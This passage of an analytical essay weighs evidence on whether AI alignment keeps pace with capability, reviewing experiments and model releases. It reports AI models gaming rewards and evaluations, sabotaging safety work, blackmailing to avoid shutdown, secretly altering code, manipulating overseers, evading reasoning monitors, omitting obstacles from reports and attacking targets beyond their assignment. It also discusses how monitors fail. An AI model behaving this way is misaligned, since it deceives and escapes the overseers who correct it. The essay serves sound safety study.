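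Pope's narrower use of the phrase requires only a rapid rise in *C*.

Soares and Yudkowsky's wider argument that superintelligence would kill everyone assumes even less about the shape of the curve. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they say that thresholds are likely, but that the argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass humans, quickly or slowly. In their view, thresholds matter mainly because they leave less time to respond.

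## Have capability and alignment come apart in controlled experiments?

Researchers have produced a gap between capability and alignment in the laboratory, most clearly in a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else.

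The agent practiced on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. The researchers then moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach. The agent still avoided the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

This failure is called goal misgeneralization. A system keeps its skill in a new situation but uses it to pursue a goal other than the one training rewarded. The reward in CoinRun was exactly what the designers wanted, so a better reward would not have helped. Going for the coin and going right earned the same score in every training level, so the reward did not favor either goal, as in Soares's argument that goals are a free parameter.

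*CoinRun* (2023) repeats the experiment and gives figures. The standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since an agent running through a level will often hit the coin by accident. If the standard agent had collected every coin in training, its retention ratio for alignment would be 0.59. Subtracting the baseline from both scores lowers the ratio to 3.63/44.50, or about 0.08. Even the 3.63-point difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

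Langosco and colleagues found the same failure in other games. In one, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept going to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese. In another, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it chased the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

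In the CoinRun network, the part that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward learned different wrong goals. The estimates were highest at the wall where levels ended, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. Anyone inferring the agent's goal from the estimates would have expected it to stop at the wall. This is weak evidence that inspecting a system's goals before a sharp left turn could give the wrong answer.

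CoinRun comes close to measuring capability and alignment under the same shift, because an agent can't reach the end of a modified level without skill. But when the researchers varied the training, they measured capability on the training levels, by counting deaths and stuck agents, and alignment on the modified levels, by counting missed coins. The shift was also very favorable to capability, since moving a coin doesn't change how high the agent has to jump. The researchers chose a change that would separate two goals without affecting the skills needed, so the experiment shows that a gap between capability and alignment can exist but gives little evidence about how often one would arise by itself. The experiment also doesn't plot alignment against capability, and nothing in it resembles mastering a new field.

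When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. The maze required more variation, and the mouse kept favoring the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. In all these cases, the researchers knew which two goals the training had failed to separate. Developers of a general system would have to guess, and some of its possible goals would differ only in situations that they could not safely create.

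### When larger agents did worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens as a system becomes more capable, which CoinRun can't show. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, they trained agents of different sizes on rewards that were deliberately slightly wrong. The four simulated tasks were controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task, they defined a true reward, which represented what the designers wanted, and trained the agents on one or more proxies for it, with nine proxies across the four tasks.

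In one traffic task, an agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little, but large networks learned to stop the car on the ramp and never merge.

An example with invented numbers shows why stopping on the ramp raises the proxy reward. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and a tenth is on the ramp. If the tenth car merges, all ten travel at 50 miles per hour. If it stops, the other nine travel at 60, and the average over all ten rises to 54. The proxy reward is then 8% higher, even though the tenth driver never reaches their destination.

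As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it dropped suddenly at a certain network size while the proxy reward rose. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions, and they are the closest thing in these experiments to a discontinuity in alignment. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted them. The traffic case suggests how behavior can change suddenly without a sudden gain in general ability. A car either merges or stays on the ramp, so an agent that finds staying slightly more rewarding will change its behavior completely.

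Some of the suddenness could be due to chance, as with the small addition networks that Zhao and colleagues trained from many random starts. But the large and small traffic agents followed recognizably different strategies, so chance is less likely to be the whole explanation.

Factors other than network size also affected the result. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic task, agents with finer control over their acceleration earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. The proxies were reasonable, since most of them correlated strongly with the true reward.

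Four proxy rewards did no harm as networks grew. In one case, the researchers rewarded a plane in the game Riverraid for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although they wanted it to score points. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more by passing checkpoints. A wrong reward can therefore still produce good results if it encourages the skill the designers need.

The five failures also differed in severity, and some developers would have been happy with the larger agents in two of them. The larger pandemic agents imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The researchers counted this as a failure because their true reward included the political cost of restricting people before they could see a crisis. The larger insulin agents reduced the patient's medical risk but made treatment more expensive, which counted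 as a failure for a patient who wanted the cheapest treatment.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could detect bad agents without access to the true reward. The monitors compared each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. Several did well on some tasks, but every monitor scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

The experiment tested a related claim, that agents that get better at pursuing a flawed reward can earn less true reward, and that the drop can be abrupt. It didn't test whether capabilities generalize further than alignment, because it measured skill and true reward mostly in the simulations the agents had trained in and had no held-out domain. The agents were also tiny and had no model of their designers. Their failures came from the reward they had received throughout training, whereas Soares expects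 trouble even when training scores look right.

### A smooth rise and fall

The same problem can also produce a smooth curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied language models that learn from a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings. Collecting enough ratings from people would have been expensive, so the paper used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores, called gold scores, as the truth. Smaller reward models, trained on the large model's judgments, served as proxies.

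One way to optimize against a proxy is best-of-*n* sampling. The language model writes *n* answers to a question, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With a larger *n* the selection is stricter, and the chosen answers differ more from what the model would normally write. The researchers measured this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the selection changes nothing. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gold score, measured from where it started, closely follows

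*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*).

Here *a* describes how much early optimization raises the true score, and *b* describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the true score is 1.875 at *d* = 2.5 and peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5. It falls back to 1.875 at *d* = 7.5 and to zero at *d* = 10. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who could see only the proxy would believe that the model was still improving.

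These values make the arithmetic easy but are unrealistic for best-of-*n*, where the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Reaching *d* = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each question. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula to results with up to 1,000 answers, where *d* is about 2.4, and then tested it with 60,000, where *d* is about 3.2. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the earlier results.

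The curve for reinforcement learning also rises, peaks and falls, but it has a slightly different form, *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), with its own values of *a* and *b*. The gain returns to zero at twice the peak's distance with best-of-*n*, and at about 2.7 times with reinforcement learning. The value of *b* falls smoothly as the proxy reward model gets larger, so a larger model allows more optimization before *R* starts to fall.

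Gao and colleagues suggest that most of the decline comes from a distribution shift that the optimization creates. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout the proxy's training data, so the proxy learns to score longer answers higher. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in that data, even though the extra length no longer improves them.

One finding is mild evidence against the idea that stronger systems will exploit a proxy more. A language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) peaked at almost the same *d* as one with 1.2 billion, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers had expected the larger model to overoptimize faster. But they tested only two sizes, and the fivefold difference between them is small compared with Pan's experiments, where the largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many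 parameters as the smallest.

Averaging may partly explain why the curve was smooth here and abrupt in the traffic simulation. Gao and colleagues averaged scores over many kinds of question, so the overall score could move gradually even if the model changed its approach abruptly on some of them. Pan and colleagues followed one task at a time, so a change of strategy affected the whole result. The experiments also differed in that Gao and colleagues mostly varied the amount of optimization and the quality of the proxy, while Pan and colleagues mostly varied the capability of the agent.

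*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supports the smooth curve for methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula from reinforcement learning still fits, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve. In these experiments, smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length, so greater capability does not always make this problem worse.

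The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much human supervision helps. Suppose developers collect fresh ratings and retrain the reward model *k* times at equal intervals as the policy moves away from its starting point. Under simplifying assumptions that Gao and colleagues did not test, the final score rises by *bd* log *k*, so going from one round to four would add about 1.4*bd*. This is consistent with the view that alignment can keep up as long as people continue to provide corrections, though each doubling of the number of rounds adds only the same amount.

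None of these curves directly measures the gap that Soares predicts. The horizontal axis shows the amount of optimization rather than capability, and the gold score combines competence with doing what the raters want. The raters were also simulated, so the experiment leaves out any difference between what real people approve of and what they want. Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they think that systems able to do so might show phase changes that break the trend. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a milder form of the problem in today's models, which seldom fail outright but learn to look good under evaluation without meeting the real objective.

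### Narrow training that spreads bad conduct

Experiments with larger language models have found that conduct, including misconduct, can generalize surprisingly far. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the models also gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views, which had nothing to do with code. This spread from narrow training to broad misconduct is called emergent misalignment. It differs from a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to drop its restrictions, because the affected models may still refuse directly harmful requests.

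Other researchers have reproduced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. They found it in three families of openly available models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Training a very small addition to the network is sometimes enough to cause it, even when the addition can adjust the network's processing along only one direction.

These models lost little capability. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs each model trained on harmful material with a control that had the same training settings and random seed but learned from different answers. On tests that include school science and mathematics, the harmful group lost 1.36 percentage points on average and the controls gained 0.14. The difference of 1.50 points is too small to explain a broad change in conduct. This is good evidence that a small amount of training can change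 alignment and leave capability almost intact. However, the capability tests were ordinary exams, while the alignment tests covered kinds of situations far from the training, so capability and alignment were not measured under the same change from training conditions.

Emergent misalignment also differs from a small sharp left turn because the researchers trained the bad conduct in and were surprised by how far it spread. If conduct in one field is closely linked to conduct in others, the effects of rewarding the wrong thing can spread, but good conduct should spread too when developers reward the right thing. The result undermines confidence that a model will stay aligned through further training, as well as the idea that good conduct is a set of separate habits that each work only where people taught them.

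Emergent misalignment seems to increase with model size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares 13 models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, and finds a correlation of 0.67 between size and emergent misalignment, which would account for a little under half of the variation between models. It also finds that models finish learning the narrow task before the misalignment appears. Developers who stopped training at that point might get the skill without the misalignment. But if they tested the model's conduct then and continued training, they would miss the misalignment that appeared later.

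The reliability of the effect is disputed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces it but finds that it depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training text. Changing these properties without changing the text's meaning affected whether researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign a model. The same experiments found no sudden internal change that reliably predicted when misalignment would begin, so they offer little support for the hope that a model's internals could provide an early warning. The network's internal changes went back and forth throughout training, whether its behavior was improving or worsening.

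Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is broad but uneven across questions. They used the network's internal activity before the harmful training to partly predict which answers would get worse. They also tried different training schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. This suggests that some goals or habits, like going right in CoinRun, are much easier to learn than others, even when the narrow task doesn't distinguish between them.

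A result from Anthropic is closer to what Soares fears, because nobody directly trained the model to misbehave. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI paper by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes the experiment. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave models factual knowledge about reward hacking, which means earning reward through loopholes, and then trained them on tasks that had such loopholes. The models learned to exploit the loopholes, which improved their scores, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work. The researchers had supplied both the knowledge of hacking and the flawed tasks, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training would have this effect.

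### Rewarding good conduct

Jagadeesh and colleagues asked whether good conduct can spread as bad conduct does. They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and used a language model to generate realistic conversations that would test these traits. The conversations covered 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a user has less than an hour to make the lights on a fleet of warehouse robots look brighter for a visitor, and a good answer avoids a risky update to the whole fleet.

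They then trained two models with the same amount of computing power. The first received the usual reinforcement learning data. For the second, they replaced 5% of that data with the new conversations and rewarded answers that showed the traits. On other conversations of the same type, the second model scored 0.607 and the first scored 0.406.

The second model also did better on 44 of 53 (83%) independent tests of alignment, safety and benefit to users, including tests of deception, reward hacking and mental health. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, and three tests showed a significant decline.

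A separate experiment used only health conversations for the 5%. This was a harder test because the added material contained no lessons about honest code or obeying rules. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by an average of 11.3 points. On coding problems with no honest solution, it avoided cheating in 40.0% of cases, compared with 13.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers instead left out health and science, the model still improved on health tests.

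The benefit came from rewarding the traits, not just from adding the conversations. When the researchers rewarded general helpfulness in the same conversations, they found no significant improvement on any of the 10 tests they checked.

These results support the optimists on an important point, because alignment training carried over to tasks that look very different from the training, with no obvious loss of capability. The trait-trained model scored higher than the ordinary one on graduate-level science questions (76.2% against 71.5%) and realistic software engineering (30.5% against 23.4%). Its small gains in competition mathematics and following instructions could be due to chance.

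Some of the improvement reflects greater caution. The trait-trained model refused, fully or partly, in 23.9% of alignment test cases, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model. In everyday conversations its refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But refusals can't explain most of the gain, because on the cases that both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better in 19 of 20 tests.

The model's scores may also have improved because it had become better at recognizing tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests used material from real users, and the model improved on 14 of those 16. But the average gain on them was only 3.6 points, noticeably less than the gain across all the tests. The researchers acknowledge that recognizing tests could still have contributed to the improvement.

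The researchers measured both capability and alignment, but we can't calculate the gap between two retention ratios from their results. The model gained about 20 points on the kind of conversation it had trained on and 9 points elsewhere, but these scores come from different tests of different difficulty. The researchers also didn't measure capability at comparable distances from the capability training data. The alignment tests may not all measure the same thing, since the average correlation between pairs of tests was only 0.107 across OpenAI's released models. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, however, found in a narrower setting that models that ranked high for alignment on one task tended to rank high on the others, even with the effect of capability removed.

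The tests may also be closer to the training than they look. A model that has learned not to invent medical evidence may use the same habit when it reports honestly on its code. Jagadeesh and colleagues think this shared structure probably explains their result. It would help alignment in any situation where the habit still applies. But the tests covered only situations that people understood well enough to write a scoring guide for, and none involved autonomous learning.

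### Does good conduct survive further training?

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo their trait-trained model's good conduct by training it to give bad medical advice. Its scores on three broader alignment tests fell by 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16, while a comparison model's fell by 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27. Both models got much worse at giving health advice, so the trait-trained model had learned the harmful behavior, but the harm spread much less beyond health advice. The comparison model had not been through the reinforcement learning stage, so it is impossible to tell whether rewarding the traits provided the protection or whether any long period of reinforcement learning would have done so.

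A more relevant test of the sharp left turn is to instill good conduct first and then make the model more capable. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes such an experiment. Midtraining is a stage between a model's initial training on general text and its later training in particular abilities. The researchers used a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well and a second on documents about AI systems that behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage.

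All three copies then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The researchers left out the usual safety training because it could have hidden the effect of the documents. Afterward, the copies performed about equally well on graduate-level science questions and programming contests.

On multiple-choice questions close to the training documents, the copy trained on documents about good conduct did best and the copy trained on documents about bad conduct did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were slightly further from the training material. In open-ended conversations the differences mostly disappeared, and on one test the copy trained on documents about bad conduct behaved better. On agentic tests, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

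The documents' effect faded, but the models' overall alignment did not fall in the same way, so this is not a clear case of alignment failing to generalize. Alignment scores rose during the reasoning training on all but one of the conversation tests, even though none of that training was about safety. OpenAI found that with either kind of document, the model was at least as aligned in conversation as it was without any. It suggests that documents about misalignment may have made the subject more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good conduct later. The experiment did not control for evaluation awareness, so scores might also have risen because better reasoning helped the models work out what was being tested.

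The contrast with the trait experiment suggests that the method of alignment training matters. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems teaches good behavior less strongly than rewarding it does, and the story training came before most of the reasoning training instead of alongside it. Stories may also be a poor choice of document. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, in which documents explaining the reasons for good conduct worked better than examples of it, and some of the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

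Capability training therefore did not break alignment in OpenAI's experiment, but this is weak evidence against Soares. The documents had so little effect outside the multiple-choice questions that later training had little to destroy, and the reasoning training produced an ordinary small model, not one that could master new fields. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) still lists whether alignment survives later reinforcement learning for capability as an important next question. Its experiments use only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They also measure capability mainly on one set of science questions, not on the kinds of prompt they use to measure conduct.

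## What do successive AI models show?

Developers run an uncontrolled version of that experiment every time they release a model. The new model has usually had more training in mathematics, coding and long tasks than the last one, and its developers check how it behaves. If alignment were failing to keep up with capability, some sign of it should appear over a long series of releases.

The evidence on capability is much better than that on alignment. Outside researchers have placed well over a hundred models on a single capability scale, while alignment tests keep changing. Stanford's *2026 AI Index Report* found that leading developers consistently report results on capability benchmarks but not on most safety benchmarks.

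### One kink in capability, perhaps two

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale has no natural unit. For reference, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores exactly 150.

The best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In a later analysis, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without that training improved by 6 points a year.

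The same data contain something close to a jump. In June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score, 130. Twelve weeks later, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, with a 90% confidence interval of 133.0 to 138.0. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken 13 months. The best scores taken once a year would show only a change in slope.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. That is 16 points above GPT-5, released 13 months earlier, and close to the earlier trend.

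There may have been a second kink in the capabilities trend in late 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz summarizes its finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), the researchers think about 80% of the acceleration could come from greater use of AI in research and development.

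Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. But Epoch's scores for released models allow a rough comparison. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or about 13 points a year. It then rose 1.7 times as fast, at 22 points a year, to reach 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

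Much of that difference comes from Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released 12 days earlier, scored 157.7. If the comparison ends with that model, the later rate is 16 points a year, only 1.3 times the earlier one. Some of the gain was also Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, whose best model was about 3 points ahead in October 2025. Mowshowitz grants that anyone looking only at released models could argue that capabilities jumped once, at Mythos, the family that shares its underlying model with Fable, and otherwise improved at the same rate as before. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

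### Task horizons and their ceiling

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. From 2019 through 2025, time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year. In January 2026 the record was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly progress overtook her forecast.

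Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after the previous record holder, so the point estimates imply that the time horizon doubled in two months. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean almost no progress, and the high end a doubling every three weeks. The estimate is imprecise because METR had few tasks that long, and its staff had often guessed how long a person would need for them.

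METR (2026) also introduced a larger set of tasks and new testing software in January, and re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models on its earlier list. The new values mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, so the revision probably didn't create the trend. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. It also doesn't measure some models.

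Misconduct can also make a capability measurement unreliable. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model repeatedly found ways to score well without doing the tasks. Its estimated time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, and METR considered the result meaningless. A graph of capability against alignment could not reliably place this model on either axis.

In November, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the results. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgment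 than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Results from inside companies show a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that the length they could handle at least doubled in seven months, though the mix of tasks may have changed. But in October they still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, even though METR had credited an earlier model with 12 hours on its own tests. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to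 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate ability because they favor tasks with clear-cut answers. He finds that at an 80% success rate, time horizons on OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

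Reinforcement learning has produced large gains on tasks where software can check the answer, but some of that skill doesn't carry over to other tasks. Today's models may therefore have a capability ratio, *C*, well below 1 in domains that require judgment, even while their scores in mathematics and coding rise steeply.

### New environments and unwritten reasoning

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing a held-out domain. It measures how efficiently a system learns new skills in abstract, game-like environments it hasn't seen before. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software OpenAI had adapted to the model and 62.7% with neutral software from the ARC Prize Foundation, which organizes the benchmark. The second figure is better for comparing models. The foundation had earlier recorded 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 30% for Claude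 Opus 5.

| Model, with its release date in 2026 | ECI | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 155 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 162 | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 166 | 63% |

These models span seven months and differ by 11 points on the ECI, a gain that takes a little over nine months at the usual rate. On ARC-AGI-3, they go from almost complete failure to a score above 60%. An index that combines many benchmarks can rise smoothly even if models master each benchmark abruptly, because they master different ones at different times. The straight ECI line is therefore weak evidence that individual abilities arrive gradually. ARC-AGI-3 is not a measure of general ability, because its environments are closed puzzles with fixed rules.

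Another possible jump is in how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning, known as its chain of thought (CoT). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the same project had forecast that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade, so even the low end of the wider range is beyond the 2028 forecast. The exact value is uncertain because Astra was close to the top of the scale.

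This gain in capability also makes alignment harder to check. Developers look for signs of misconduct in what a model writes as it reasons, and a model that can reason for longer without writing gives them less to read.

### Conduct from one release to the next

Developers report on alignment mainly in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and usually compare it with one or two recent ones. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The newer model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks at first, so OpenAI adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests.

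Anthropic's account of its own models is more favorable. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the company said that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 did as well as or better than its recent models on most alignment measures. Outside evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR, tested the models before release.

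Comparisons between successive models can miss a slow decline. Suppose each release behaves one point worse than the last on a 100-point test, and each comparison has a margin of error of three points. Developers could report no clear change in every system card, even though the score would be ten points lower after ten releases. Detecting the decline would require giving the first and last models the same test. But developers replace old tests because a test that every model passes no longer helps them find faults, and scores on the new test can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

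Angus Lynch and colleagues found that many models resorted to blackmail in simulations where they learned they might be shut down (recounted in Gleave, 2025, *AI in 2025*). In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reported no blackmail in 50,000 runs of these simulations, but warned that the improvement might not extend to other situations. Two months later, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* described new simulations in which models secretly altered code, helped with fraud and manipulated their overseers.

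Successive models improved on the original test until it no longer detected any misalignment. The later simulations suggest that this improvement covered a narrower range of behavior than the score implied. They don't give a rate comparable to the earlier one, because Anthropic changed the situations and searched for new kinds of failure.

AISI has published a comparison that points the other way. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed unrequested attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests and outputs, switched off.

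The rate of completed attacks depends on both willingness and skill. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 35% of runs. If Astra succeeded in 83% of its attempts and Sol in 18%, the completion rates would be 29% and 6%, with no difference in alignment. The increase could also come entirely from a greater willingness to attack. Counting attempts separately from successes would distinguish these explanations. Because the classifiers were switched off, the figure also doesn't describe the model as the public uses it.

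Anthropic's overall risk rating rose from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. A more capable model can do more damage with the same faults, so the higher rating doesn't necessarily mean that the newer model behaves worse.

The public record also leaves out some of the models that did worst. Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope. A graph of released models therefore omits GPT-6.1 Astra and shows little change between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The more carefully developers screen models before release, the steadier such a graph will look, regardless of how the models they train behave.

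### Which safety tests measure capability?

Scores on a safety test can also rise just because models have become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *Safetywashing*. They ran 12 capability benchmarks on 26 chat models and extracted the single factor that best explained the differences in scores, which accounted for 71% of the variation. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on a safety test matched their ranking on this factor. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative one would mean that more capable models tended to score worse on safety.

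| Test | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

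For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore measured capability at least as well as a typical capability test. If developers used ETHICS to track alignment, alignment would appear to keep pace with capability almost automatically, which would hide any gap between them.

The tests near the bottom of the table measure how models tend to behave, whereas ETHICS tests moral knowledge. This fits Soares's warning that answering moral questions well shows only that a model has knowledge. Ren and colleagues caution that scores on a test of behavior could also rise with capability, so the distinction shouldn't be relied on without measuring that relationship.

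Of the results in this record, the one on sycophancy comes closest to showing a widening gap. More capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Training on human ratings could explain at most part of this, through raters' liking for agreement. The correlation was almost as strong (−65.6%) among base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots. However, a correlation between rankings doesn't measure how much worse the models became, and sycophancy is only one kind of conduct.

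These models are also old. Llama 3 70B, from April 2024, was among the most capable, and its ECI of about 123 is more than 40 points below GPT-6 Astra's. The study's coverage therefore ends almost exactly where the kink in capability begins, and its correlations may not hold for reasoning models.

### Do errors become more systematic?

Soares expects a capable system to pursue the wrong goal competently. Another possibility is that more capable models mostly fail erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by splitting each model's errors into two parts:

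error = bias² + variance.

Bias is a consistent mistake, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. If an archer's arrows land on average 3 cm to the left of the target, with a standard deviation of 4 cm, the mean squared error is 3² + 4² = 25, and variance makes up 64% of it. If practice reduces the average miss to 1 cm and the standard deviation to 3 cm, the error falls to 1² + 3² = 10, but variance now makes up 90%. Hägele and colleagues call this share error-incoherence, and it can rise even as both bias and variance shrink.

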